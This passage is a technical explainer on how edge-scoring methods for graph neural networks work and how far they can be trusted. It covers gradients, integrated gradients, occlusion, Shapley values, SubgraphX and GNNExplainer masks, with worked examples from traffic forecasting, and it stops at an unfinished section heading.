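# Explanation methods for graph neural networks: edge masks, attribution and how far they can be trusted

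## Graph neural networks and what an explanation of one claims

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join some of them. Many kinds of data can be represented as graphs, such as atoms joined by bonds, papers joined by citations, and traffic sensors joined by stretches of road. A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a vector, called the state, for every node and updates it using the node's own state and the information that arrives along edges from its neighbours. It can make predictions about single nodes, such as the speed at a sensor in half an hour, or about a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. An explainer takes one such prediction and gives every edge a number, called the edge score, which is meant to express how much the prediction depended on that edge. "Depended" can mean several things here, and we can tell them apart by looking at how the network computes.

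### One layer of message passing

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models follow a common scheme, which they named message passing. In each layer, every node receives a vector, the message, from each of its neighbours. It adds the messages up, and an update function turns the total and the node's old state into its new state. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write the same layer with a coefficient in front of each message. With a sum over the neighbours u of node v, it reads:

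h′(v) = φ( h(v), Σ c(u,v) · ψ(h(u), h(v)) )

The message function ψ computes a vector from the states at the two ends of the edge, and the coefficient c(u,v) scales that vector. The sum aggregates the scaled vectors, though some networks use a mean or a maximum instead. The update function φ then computes the new state h′(v). Architectures differ mostly in how they obtain the coefficient, which matters a good deal for edge scores.

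Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, set each neighbour's weight to 1. Their Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) multiplies the node's own state by 1 + ε, where ε is a constant or a trainable number, adds the neighbours' states, and passes the total through a small multi-layer network. Summing lets a layer distinguish a node with two neighbours in some state from a node with four neighbours in that same state. A layer that averages cannot do this, because the two means are identical.

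*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales each message according to how well connected the two nodes are. It first gives every node an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that the sum includes the node's own state. It then divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges, including the self-loop. For example, a node with three neighbours has degree 4. If one of those neighbours has no other connection, its degree is 2, and messages between the two are multiplied by a coefficient of 1/√8, or about 0.35. Removing one of the other two neighbours raises the coefficient to 1/√6, or about 0.41, although the edge itself hasn't changed. Kipf and Welling also allow weighted edges, in which case the edge weight multiplies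 the message and the degree is a sum of weights.

In a graph attention network (GAT), by Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, the coefficients come from the states themselves. The layer multiplies every state by a shared matrix, joins the two transformed states of an edge end to end, takes the product with a trained vector and applies a simple nonlinearity. This yields one raw score per edge. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total over the neighbourhood, then turns them into positive coefficients that sum to one. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the last neighbour, the other two would get 0.73 and 0.27. Several such mechanisms, called heads, usually run side by side, and the layer concatenates or averages their results. Since the states change with the input, the same edge can carry a large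 coefficient for one input and a small one for the next. (Whether these attention weights already amount to an explanation is a dispute of its own, which a later section takes up.)

The coefficient on an edge depends on other edges in a GCN or GAT, but not in a GIN. A score for a single edge in a GCN or GAT therefore always rests on some assumption about the rest of the neighbourhood.

### Depth, and the computation graph

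Each layer moves information across one edge. In the second layer, the neighbours' states already include information from their own neighbours, so after k layers a node's state reflects everything within k steps of it and nothing beyond. Veličković and colleagues note that network depth limits this reach in GATs, as in GCNs.

A node's computation graph is the part of the graph that can influence the prediction for that node. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a separate copy of each node for every layer, and with edges that run only from one layer to the next. A single road link can therefore appear in it several times. In a two-layer network, the link from A to V appears once in the first layer, where it contributes to V's intermediate state, and once in the second, where it carries A's updated state to V. An explainer that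 returns one score per link merges these appearances, while one that works on the computation graph can score them separately.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an early and widely used explainer, starts from a node's computation graph because it "fully determines all the information the GNN uses" for that node. An explanation can then be a small subgraph of the computation graph. Degree normalisation is a small exception. In a one-layer GCN, the coefficient between a node V and its neighbour A depends on A's degree, which includes A's edges to nodes outside V's computation graph. Removing one of those edges changes the prediction at V, although no message travels along it to V.

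### Adding time

A forecaster predicts future values at the nodes from their past values, so it must also model time. *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2023) describes the general setting, in which each node has one time series, forecasts use a window of past observations, and a graph restricts which other series may inform each forecast. The modeller has to choose how to build that graph. For traffic, the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists choices including whether nodes stand for sensors or road segments, whether edges have a direction, and whether edge weights are zeros and ones or decay with road distance.

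*Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2023) distinguishes two common ways to combine the graph with time, called time-then-space and time-and-space. In a time-then-space model, a sequence encoder such as a recurrent network first condenses each sensor's history separately into a vector. The graph layers then pass these vectors between sensors, so each edge is used once per graph layer. *Relational Conformal Prediction for Correlated Time Series* (2025) uses this arrangement as its template. A time-and-space model exchanges messages between sensors while still processing their histories.

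*Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known example of the time-and-space design, DCRNN. Li and colleagues tested it on 207 highway sensors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The edge weight between two sensors is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the road distance between them and σ is the standard deviation of the distances, and it is zero beyond a cut-off distance. The network divides the weights by the degree so that they act like the probabilities of a random walk along the roads, in both directions. To model time, it uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a cell that processes a series step by step, with two gates that control how much of its previous state it keeps. Li and colleagues replaced the matrix products inside the GRU with graph convolutions, so that every gate at a sensor also uses data from neighbouring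 sensors. An encoder built from these cells processes the past data, and a decoder produces the forecasts. *Spatiotemporal Forecasting of Incidents and Congestion with Implications for Sustainable Traffic Control* (2025) builds on the same cell.

Each GRU step contains three graph convolutions, so with a history of twelve readings, one recurrent layer of the encoder runs 36 of them before the decoder produces any output. This complicates explanation because a single score for a road link combines all of the link's uses in these convolutions, across different moments.

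### Three sensors

A much smaller forecaster can show most of what can go wrong. It has one layer and no nonlinearity, and it forecasts the reading at sensor V as the weighted mean of the latest readings at three neighbours, A, B and C. The readings are standardised, as in DCRNN, so zero is the average and 2.0 is two standard deviations above it.

| Neighbour | Edge weight | Standardised reading | Contribution to the forecast |
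|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Forecast for V | | | 0.80 |

The edge from A has the largest weight, but the edge from B contributes twice as much, the most of any edge, because A is close to its average and B is far above its own. C's contribution is negative, so it lowers the forecast. Using the edge weights to explain this forecast would wrongly rank A first among the sources of the 0.80.

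Even the contributions depend on the choice of zero point. Suppose that all three sensors, and V, have an average of 60 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The readings are then 65, 80 and 50 km/h, and the forecast is 68 km/h, which is the table's 0.80 in other units. Calculated in km/h, the contributions are 39, 24 and 5, so A now comes first. The ranking changes because the standardised version measures how far each neighbour moves the forecast away from a normal day, while the version in km/h measures it from a road on which nothing moves. For most purposes, a normal day is the more sensible comparison.

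### Three questions behind one score

Di Mauro and colleagues remark that an attribution is meaningful only relative to a question about the model. In practice, people treat edge scores as answers to at least three questions, one of which is not about the model.

*What did the model use?* This question is about the computation that took place for this input. In the three-sensor case, the answer is complete once the zero point is fixed, because the contributions add up to the forecast. He and colleagues show that the prediction of a one-layer linear network with sum aggregation can always be split into contributions from each neighbour. Deeper, nonlinear networks have no such obvious split. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only if another path forms a cycle with it. The edge and the path determine the prediction together, so any division of the credit between them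 is partly arbitrary.

Asking what the model would predict if an edge were gone means asking about a computation that never took place. If the edge from B disappears, the weights of A and C may stay at 0.6 and 0.1, or the model may rescale them to sum to one, and the two forecasts differ. Di Mauro and colleagues call the first intervention message suppression and the second structural deletion, and they prove that the two agree in a GIN with sum aggregation. Fidelity tests, which delete edges and measure the change in the output, have the same ambiguity. Ablation is a related but separate experiment in which one removes a component, usually retrains the model, and measures the loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues did this with the graph convolution in DCRNN and found a much higher validation error, so the road graph as a whole was evidently useful. An ablation of this kind cannot show whether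 one particular link mattered for one particular forecast.

A traffic engineer usually wants to know what causes what on the road, but a forecaster is not built to answer that. Cini and colleagues assume only "a predictive causality à la Granger", after the economist Clive Granger, which means that the past values of some series make the forecast of another more accurate. If a stadium empties and the crowd reaches B ten minutes before it reaches V, by different roads, then B is an excellent predictor of V. The model will rightly rely on B, and a high score for the edge from B correctly describes the model, but closing the road between B and V would not reduce the congestion at V. Explainers are also limited to scoring edges that are in the graph. In DCRNN, two sensors farther apart than the cut-off distance have no edge, however strongly one affects the other.

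### Faithful or merely convincing

Research on language models distinguishes between faithful and plausible explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, "V will be fast because A, the nearest sensor, is fast" sounds right to anyone who knows the road, but it is misleading for the standardised forecast above, because B contributed twice as much as A.

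Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because people who could recognise the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. For example, Li and colleagues write that future traffic speed depends more on downstream traffic than on upstream traffic, whereas the 2026 survey describes jams as spreading to downstream neighbours. Two reviewers with these expectations would judge the same edge ranking in opposite ways, and neither judgement would show whether the ranking reflects what the network computed.

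Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers assess it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Every list of edge scores relies on one such assumption, that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. The three-sensor forecaster satisfies it, but the cycle of Ying and colleagues does not. Jacovi and Goldberg would also give up the yes-or-no verdict, since an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something. They would instead ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, which seems a more useful standard for edge scores too.

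Most of the methods in the following sections are post-hoc explainers, which probe a trained network without changing it. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) divides them into instance-level methods, which explain one prediction at a time, and model-level methods, which look for patterns that drive a class of predictions in general. Edge scores are instance-level explanations. The alternative to a post-hoc explainer is a self-explaining network, which selects a subgraph as its explanation and then predicts from that subgraph. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that such a network is faithful by construction, because a claim of inherent interpretability has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc explanation.

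*Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models* (2026) applies that warning to a forecaster for 498 sensors on England's strategic road network. At every time step, a gate in each graph attention layer records what share of a sensor's update came from its neighbours. The paper states that this share "establishes nothing in isolation", because it comes from the model being explained, and compares it with two references from outside the model, one of which is the traffic state measured at every sensor.

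## Scoring edges by gradients and by removal

The simplest post-hoc explainers need only the trained network. Some measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an edge weight, and others remove the edge and compare the outputs with and without it. For the three-sensor forecaster, these methods produce three different sets of scores, which disagree about whether the edge from A raises or lowers the forecast.

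### Four formulas for one edge

Let f be the output to explain, such as the forecast at V, and let w(e) be the weight of edge e. The edge gradient is

s(e) = ∂f / ∂w(e)

An edge's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the edge's weight changes, with everything else at its actual value. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes it for every edge in a single backward pass. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) treats the gradient's sign as the direction of the edge's influence and uses zero as the threshold for keeping an edge. Sensitivity analysis, an older variant described in a survey by Yuan and colleagues, squares the gradient and so loses the direction.

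Gradient times input scores an edge by multiplying its weight by its gradient, w(e) · ∂f/∂w(e). This score is a linear estimate of how far the output would fall if the weight were set to zero. On an unweighted graph, where every weight is 1, the score equals the edge gradient.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for neural networks in general, replaces the single gradient with an average along a path. Each edge gets a gate g(e) that multiplies its message, and all gates rise together from 0, where no messages pass, to 1, the intact network:

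s(e) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂g(e) dt, with every gate at t

In practice, a program computes the gradient at a number of values of t, perhaps 50, and takes the mean. Di Mauro and colleagues give the completeness identity for edge gates, which holds up to the error of this numerical integration:

Σ s(e) = f(all gates at 1) − f(all gates at 0)

The identity can also be used to check whether there are enough steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to graph-based models of the Earth system, computes the difference between the identity's two sides as a percentage of the true change in the output. This difference still varied significantly with only four steps.

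Occlusion compares two complete predictions:

s(e) = f(G) − f(G without e)

Scoring edges by removal takes one prediction for the full graph and one more for each edge, so a graph with 1,000 edges takes 1,001 predictions. "Without e" can again mean either suppressing the messages sent along e or deleting e from the graph structure.

### The three sensors again

If the sum at V uses the edge weights unchanged, the gradient with respect to each weight is the reading at the other end of that edge.

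| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient, coefficients fixed | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Gradient times weight, integrated gradients, message suppression | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Edge gradient through the normalisation | −0.3 | 1.2 | −1.8 |

The fixed-coefficient gradient shows which edge would change the forecast most if its weight grew by a given amount. It doesn't depend on the weight itself, so it is a poor measure of contribution on a weighted graph. B would still get 2.0 if its edge had a weight of 0.001 and contributed almost nothing. Squaring the gradient would also rank C above A.

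Multiplying by the weight gives the contributions from the previous section, which add up to 0.80. Integrated gradients (with the gate on the finished message) and message suppression give the same contributions here because the forecast is a linear function of the messages. He et al. note that this equivalence holds for one-layer linear networks in general. The gradient with respect to the readings equals the edge weights, so it ranks A first again.

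The last row applies if the network divides by the total weight. The forecast f is then Σwx / Σw, and its gradient with respect to one weight is (x − f) / Σw. Since the weights sum to one, each gradient is the reading minus the forecast of 0.80. A's reading of 0.5 is above average but below the forecast, so more weight on A lowers the forecast. If A's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the forecast falls to 0.77 with rescaling and rises to 0.85 without it.

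Which row to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know where the 0.80 came from needs the contributions. Someone who doubts the graph needs the gradient through the normalisation. In DCRNN, for example, a small error in one road distance also changes the share of every other neighbour. (Structural deletion gives yet another set of numbers, which the section on deletion tests works out.)

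### Gates, paths and baselines

Di Mauro and colleagues compute integrated gradients in two ways. One applies the gate before the degree normalisation or attention softmax, and the other applies it to the message afterwards. The two versions can rank edges differently for the same prediction.

The method fails on the three-sensor forecaster when the gate is applied before the normalisation. As all the gates shrink together, the weighted mean stays at 0.80 until they reach zero, where it becomes 0 divided by 0. When every gate equals t, the gradients for A, B and C are −0.18/t, 0.36/t and −0.18/t. They sum to zero, but the size of each grows without limit as t approaches zero. A GCN avoids the problem because its self-loops keep the degrees above zero.

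Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Scores of 0.80, 0 and 0 for the three sensors would also satisfy it, and Di Mauro and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee that the individual scores or their order are correct.

In deeper networks, integrated gradients is also biased against distant nodes. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) points out that half-open gates in the upper layers weaken the gradient that reaches the lower ones, so the method systematically underestimates information that travels along many edges. In a linear network, a contribution c that arrives over k different edges in a row has size c·tᵏ when all gates are at t. The gradient for each edge is then c·tᵏ⁻¹, which integrates to c/k. So if a sensor three steps away moves the forecast by 0.6, each edge on its path gets 0.2, while a direct neighbour with the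 same effect gets the full 0.6. Occlusion has the opposite problem, since it gives 0.6 to each of the three edges, or 1.8 in total.

The choice of baseline also needs justification. The 2020 paper notes that a baseline without messages changes the graph's degree statistics, so the network may never have been trained on such an input. *WOMBAT* (2026), a molecular benchmark of 14 networks, sets all node and edge features to zero, on the grounds that every network then predicts that no pattern is present. *GNN-VIEW* uses the climatological mean of each field, so its scores measure departures from a normal state, as the standardised readings do for traffic.

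### Where single-edge scores break

Yuan and colleagues object that gradients measure how sensitive the output is to an input, not how important the input is, and that they fail under saturation. When an output is saturated, small changes to the input hardly affect it, so the gradients are near zero however much the inputs contributed. A common source of zero gradients is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and so has a derivative of zero for all negative inputs.

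Two small alarm models show this problem and two others. Each receives messages a and b, both equal to 1, and outputs 1, meaning congestion at V. The first model outputs min(1, a + b), so either message is enough. The second outputs max(0, a + b − 1), so both messages are necessary.

| Score for a and b | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
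| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Joint effect minus sum of single effects | 1 | −1 |

In the first model, gradients and occlusion both suggest that neither edge matters, yet removing both edges together switches off the alarm. Such redundancy is probably common on roads, because neighbouring sensors often record the same jam. In the second model, each edge gets credit for the whole output, so the scores add up to twice the output. A method that added edges one at a time to an empty graph would instead find no effect for either edge.

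Integrated gradients produces scores that add up to the correct total in both models. But the scores are the same in both, so a user cannot tell from them whether losing one sensor would be harmless or would disable the alarm.

The last row of the table measures the interaction between two edges. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses this definition for connections between the components of a neural network. It notes that two edges can interact even if neither changes the message on the other, because a later nonlinear step combines their effects. Measuring this takes a third prediction for every pair, which adds 499,500 predictions for a graph with 1,000 edges.

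Multiplying the two single scores is a shortcut that takes less computation. *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses this product to find gene traits that jointly influence predictions for yeast with two deleted genes. The product can suggest pairs to investigate, but it doesn't measure a joint effect. With integrated gradients, for example, it would be 0.25 for both alarm models.

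### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. For explanations, the players are edges or nodes, and f(S) is the output with only the players in the set S present. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) gives the formula for player i out of n:

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

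The sum runs over all sets S that do not include i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order, so φ(i) is the average effect of adding i over all orders. The values add up to the difference between the output with all players and the output with none.

With message suppression, the Shapley values for the three sensors are again 0.30, 0.60 and −0.10, because each edge adds the same amount in any order. If the network rescales the remaining weights (and forecasts the average when no neighbour is left), the values become 0.06, 1.30 and −0.56. Both sets add up to 0.80. For the alarm models, all Shapley values are 0.5, so, like integrated gradients, they do not distinguish redundancy from mutual dependence. Showing that difference requires separate interaction indices. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural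 Networks* (2025) sets out several competing definitions of these indices for groups larger than a pair.

The exact computation needs f for all 2ⁿ sets, or about a million predictions for 20 edges and a trillion for 40. Practical methods therefore approximate. *GNNShap* (2024) treats edges as players, samples a limited number of sets and evaluates them in parallel. Before it starts, it discards edges that carry no message to the target node, according to *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026). Methods that use such samples commonly fit a linear model that predicts the output from which players are present, then take its coefficients as the Shapley values.

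*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a richer substitute model whose structure mirrors the input graph. Once trained, the model yields Shapley values, with nodes as the players, and pairwise interactions without further calls to the original network. On small molecular graphs, its node scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact values (1 is a perfect match) after as few as 50 predictions. Heidari and Rabusseau report that this is 10 to 100 times fewer than two sampling methods needed. The reduction relies on interactions being mostly local, and they say that dense long-range interactions may require a larger substitute model or one with a different structure.

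### SubgraphX and the cost of searching

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, score whole connected subgraphs. Their method, SubgraphX, looks for the best subgraph with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a small part of a very large tree of options. The search starts from the full graph. Each step removes one node and its edges and, if the graph splits, keeps the largest piece. The algorithm chooses each step by balancing how well that step has scored so far against how rarely the search has tried it. Once the subgraph is small enough, the algorithm uses its score to update the record of every step that led there. After 20 such rounds, SubgraphX returns the best subgraph it has found.

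SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, treating the subgraph as one player and the other nodes within reach of the network's layers as the remaining players. It estimates this value from 100 random sets of players. To remove a node, it sets the node's features to zero but keeps its edges, because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. This leaves all the coefficients in a GCN unchanged but alters those in a GAT, where attention depends on the features. The result is a set of nodes and the edges between them, which Di Mauro and colleagues note must be converted further to give an edge ranking.

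Yuan and colleagues timed SubgraphX on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. It took 77.8 seconds per molecule, compared with 16.2 seconds for GNNExplainer. It took 865.4 seconds without the restriction to nearby nodes, and more than ten hours with exact Shapley values. Removing the explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 for SubgraphX and 0.19 for GNNExplainer. This test somewhat favours SubgraphX, because SubgraphX searches for subgraphs whose presence raises the output, while GNNExplainer searches for subgraphs that preserve the prediction.

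They consider this running time reasonable. At 77.8 seconds per explanation, however, explaining a single forecast for all 207 Los Angeles sensors would take about four and a half hours, even if every computation graph were as small as one of these molecules. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022) describes SubgraphX as unsuitable for large graphs because the search tree grows exponentially.

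### Testing groups of edges

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, avoid the search by forming groups in advance. Their example of a joint effect is the nitro group in a molecule, whose bonds lose their chemical meaning when scored separately. In a graph of n nodes, their method, SeeExplainer, takes the √n nodes with the most edges as centres and assigns the remaining nodes to them. It splits a group further whenever the numbers of edges per node in the two halves add up to more than the number for the whole group. It then removes each group, and each edge between groups, and measures the change in the output. The explanation includes each group or edge whose removal changes the output more than removing a single edge does on average.

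Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on ten graph classification datasets with a GIN and a GCN. Their fidelity measure is the drop in the output when the explanation is removed minus the drop when only the explanation remains. SeeExplainer had the highest fidelity in all 20 comparisons. On the molecular dataset MUTAG with a GIN, it reached 64.2, compared with 41.3 for the best alternative and 1.1 for GNNExplainer. The narrowest margin was 55.3 against 54.4, on DHFR with a GCN. Both the groups and the edges between them contributed. On MUTAG, fidelity fell to 11.5 without the groups and to 16.1 without the edges between them. In 11 of the 20 cases, the full explanation had higher fidelity than the sum of its two parts, which they interpret as evidence of synergy.

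The results are weaker evidence for joint effects than they look. The grouping depends only on the shape of the graph, so it may miss edges that the network combines. A group's effect also only has to exceed the average effect of a single edge, so ten average edges with no interaction would pass easily. Fidelity also depends on the explanation's size, since keeping the whole graph would reduce the subtracted term to zero. The other methods had to produce explanations at five prescribed levels of sparsity, while SeeExplainer's fidelity was practically identical at all five, so it evidently returned the same subgraph each time. A comparison at equal size that included SubgraphX would be more convincing.

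### Why plain gradients remain a strong baseline

Despite these failures, gradient saliency is a consistently strong baseline that often outperforms more sophisticated methods, according to He and colleagues, who cite the GraphFramEx benchmark of Amara and colleagues (2022).

A newer comparison, *Measuring What Matters* (2026), found a similar result for node classification. On its "edge pertinence" score, where higher is better, integrated gradients reached 0.87 and gradient times input 0.86. Plain saliency reached 0.68, still ahead of GNNExplainer at 0.54 and GraphMask, another mask-based method, at 0.43. Saliency may have scored lower than gradient times input partly because common implementations of saliency return absolute values, which discard the sign. If so, the signed edge gradient would score above 0.68. Most of the gradient methods were also tens of times faster than GNNExplainer.

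One reason for this success is that the failures above occur only when the gradient changes substantially between the intact edge and the missing one. He and colleagues measured how often the gradient changes sign by lowering each edge's mask value from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recomputing the gradient each time. In node classification, only a small percentage of edges changed sign, and this percentage rose slightly as the networks became more nonlinear. If the sign stays the same throughout, removing the edge must move the output in the direction the gradient indicates. In graph classification, almost all edges changed sign at some point, so the gradient is a much less reliable guide there.

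Gradients also retain information about size. He and colleagues show that GNNExplainer largely follows the sign of the edge gradients (the next section explains why), and they suggest that its insensitivity to their size may explain why plain gradients outperform it on some real datasets. A forecast for one sensor concerns a single node, as node classification does, which is mildly encouraging for traffic models. However, He and colleagues tested classifiers with at most five layers on unweighted graphs, and the gradient has far more opportunity to change sign in a recurrent forecaster that uses every edge dozens of times.

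## Learning a mask over the edges

An edge mask gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the edge or its message. Mask methods adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent until a few edges are enough for the prediction, then use the numbers as edge scores. GNNExplainer repeats this search for every prediction, while PGExplainer trains a second network that can produce masks for new graphs. The meaning of a mask value depends on the loss function, and the usual loss comes from classification, so using it with a forecasting model requires some extra care.

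### From mutual information to a loss

Ying and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For the predicted class Y and a candidate explanation subgraph S, it is

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class has probability 1. The trained network is fixed, so H(Y) is constant. The best explanation is then the subgraph, up to a given size, for which the network's prediction is least uncertain.

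The number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of edges, so GNNExplainer approximates the search over them. It gives each edge an independent probability of being present, then runs the network once with every edge multiplied by its probability, instead of averaging over many random subgraphs. This shortcut is mathematically justified only for convex functions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, but report that the search often finds good explanations anyway. The probabilities form the mask, m(e) = σ(M(e)), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number M(e) to a value between 0 and 1.

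GNNExplainer also replaces the entropy with cross-entropy, because low entropy rewards certainty about any class. Suppose that a network predicts congestion with probability 0.7, and that on some subgraph this probability drops to 0.01. The entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.06, so the subgraph would count as an excellent explanation of a prediction that it reverses. The cross-entropy is −log P(y), where y is the class to explain, and it rises from 0.36 to 4.6. With the two penalties in the form that He and colleagues give, the loss is

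L(m) = −log P(y | m) + α Σ m(e) + β · (mean entropy of the mask values)

The size penalty adds α to the loss for each unit of mask, so an edge stays in the mask only if it improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty. The entropy penalty is largest at a mask value of 0.5 and vanishes at either end, so it pushes each edge's value towards 0 or 1. Ying and colleagues set α to 0.005 in all their experiments.

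Each step of the search runs the network on the masked graph, backpropagates the loss to the mask and adjusts every M(e), while the network's own parameters stay fixed. Ying and colleagues use 100 to 300 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. Over 300 steps, M(e) can therefore move by about 0.3, which takes a mask value from 0.5 to 0.57 or 0.43. At these settings the result is a ranking of edges rather than a near-binary mask, and the random starting values can influence it. In one experiment, He and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5 to make sure the mask converged.

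The last step is to apply a threshold that turns the mask into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least a chosen size, and keep the connected component containing the node being explained. They set this size to that of the planted pattern in synthetic graphs and to 10 in real graphs. Real graphs have no planted pattern, so the user has to judge how large the explanation should be.

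### Why the mask follows the sign of the gradient

Suppose that the three-sensor network predicts whether V will be faster than average, with probability σ(f). With fixed coefficients, the masked output is

f(m) = 0.30 m(A) + 0.60 m(B) − 0.10 m(C)

On the full graph, f is 0.80 and the probability is 0.69. With α at 0.005 and no entropy penalty, the loss is lowest for the mask (1, 1, 0), which raises the probability to 0.71 instead of preserving it. A and B both score 1, although B contributes twice as much, and C scores 0, the same as a sensor with no influence. If α is 0.15, A also drops to 0, so whether the explanation includes A depends on α.

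He et al. prove that this is the general pattern for binary classification with sum aggregation. For one linear layer, mutual information is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges that contribute positively to the predicted class. For deeper networks, they consider one edge at a time. If the output rises steadily as the edge's mask value goes from 0 to 1, the best value is 1, and if the output falls steadily, the best value is 0. This is because the probability of the predicted class rises with the output, so any increase in the output lowers the loss. The size of the gradient affects only how quickly the mask value reaches 0 or 1.

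The penalties change this only slightly. The size penalty adds α to the slope of the loss, so an edge stays in the mask only if it raises the log-probability by more than α per unit of mask. The entropy penalty has no slope at 0.5, the average starting value. The first step therefore depends on the gradient and the size penalty, and the entropy penalty then speeds up movement in the same direction.

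He and colleagues tested the one-layer result on Negative Evidence, a task from earlier work by Faber and colleagues. Each graph has 2,000 nodes: 10 red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network learns to predict with perfect accuracy whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. If the answer is red, edges to red neighbours are evidence for the prediction, edges to blue neighbours are evidence against it, and edges to grey neighbours are irrelevant.

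When He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's masks with a simple rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is above 0.001 and 0 otherwise, the average cosine similarity was 0.998. This match is convincing because only one node in a hundred has a colour, so a mask that kept every edge would score far lower. GNNExplainer gave about zero to both blue and grey neighbours, so its user could not distinguish opposing evidence from no evidence.

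Their remedy is to run GNNExplainer again with the target class reversed, so that the second mask keeps the blue neighbours. Subtracting the second mask from the first gives signed scores, which had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. The remedy works for this network, but a single backward pass would have produced the gradients directly. In a version with three colours, the masks again matched the positive gradients (0.998), but the raw gradients no longer marked the other colours as negative, because the network could learn the evidence for each class separately.

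The agreement is looser in deeper networks. In a synthetic task where a four-layer network predicts the distance to the nearest infected node, the similarity to positive gradients was 0.847. He and colleagues also trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight real datasets and found that the masks resembled positive gradients there too. For one article in the Cora citation network, the similarity was 0.957. However, a mask that keeps every edge already reaches 0.95 if 90% of the gradients are positive, so the comparison with a full mask and with random scores, which He and colleagues also plot, is more informative than the similarity alone.

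Some resemblance remained in graph classification despite the frequent sign changes. He and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the penalties, which favour sparse, binary masks, so edges with a positive gradient at full strength tend to stay in the mask.

They state the limits of the theory plainly. It mostly covers linear networks and binary classification, and it considers edges separately, so it may miss dependencies that arise when the search adjusts all edges together. The two alarm models from the previous section show how much can depend on this. When either message is enough, both gradients are zero in the intact graph, so the positive-gradient rule drops both edges. A mask search does better, because it has to keep one message's worth of input. The size penalty doesn't favour any particular split between the two edges, and the entropy penalty then tends to keep one edge whole,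 so the random start may decide which one. (A later section covers such disagreement between runs.)

When both messages are necessary, the output is max(0, a + b − 1). If the mask values a and b both start at 0.45, the output and its gradient are zero. Only the penalties then change the mask values, and they remove both edges from the explanation. If both values start at 0.55, the gradient raises them to 1. The explanation for the same alarm therefore contains both edges or neither, depending on the starting values.

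### When the output is a forecast

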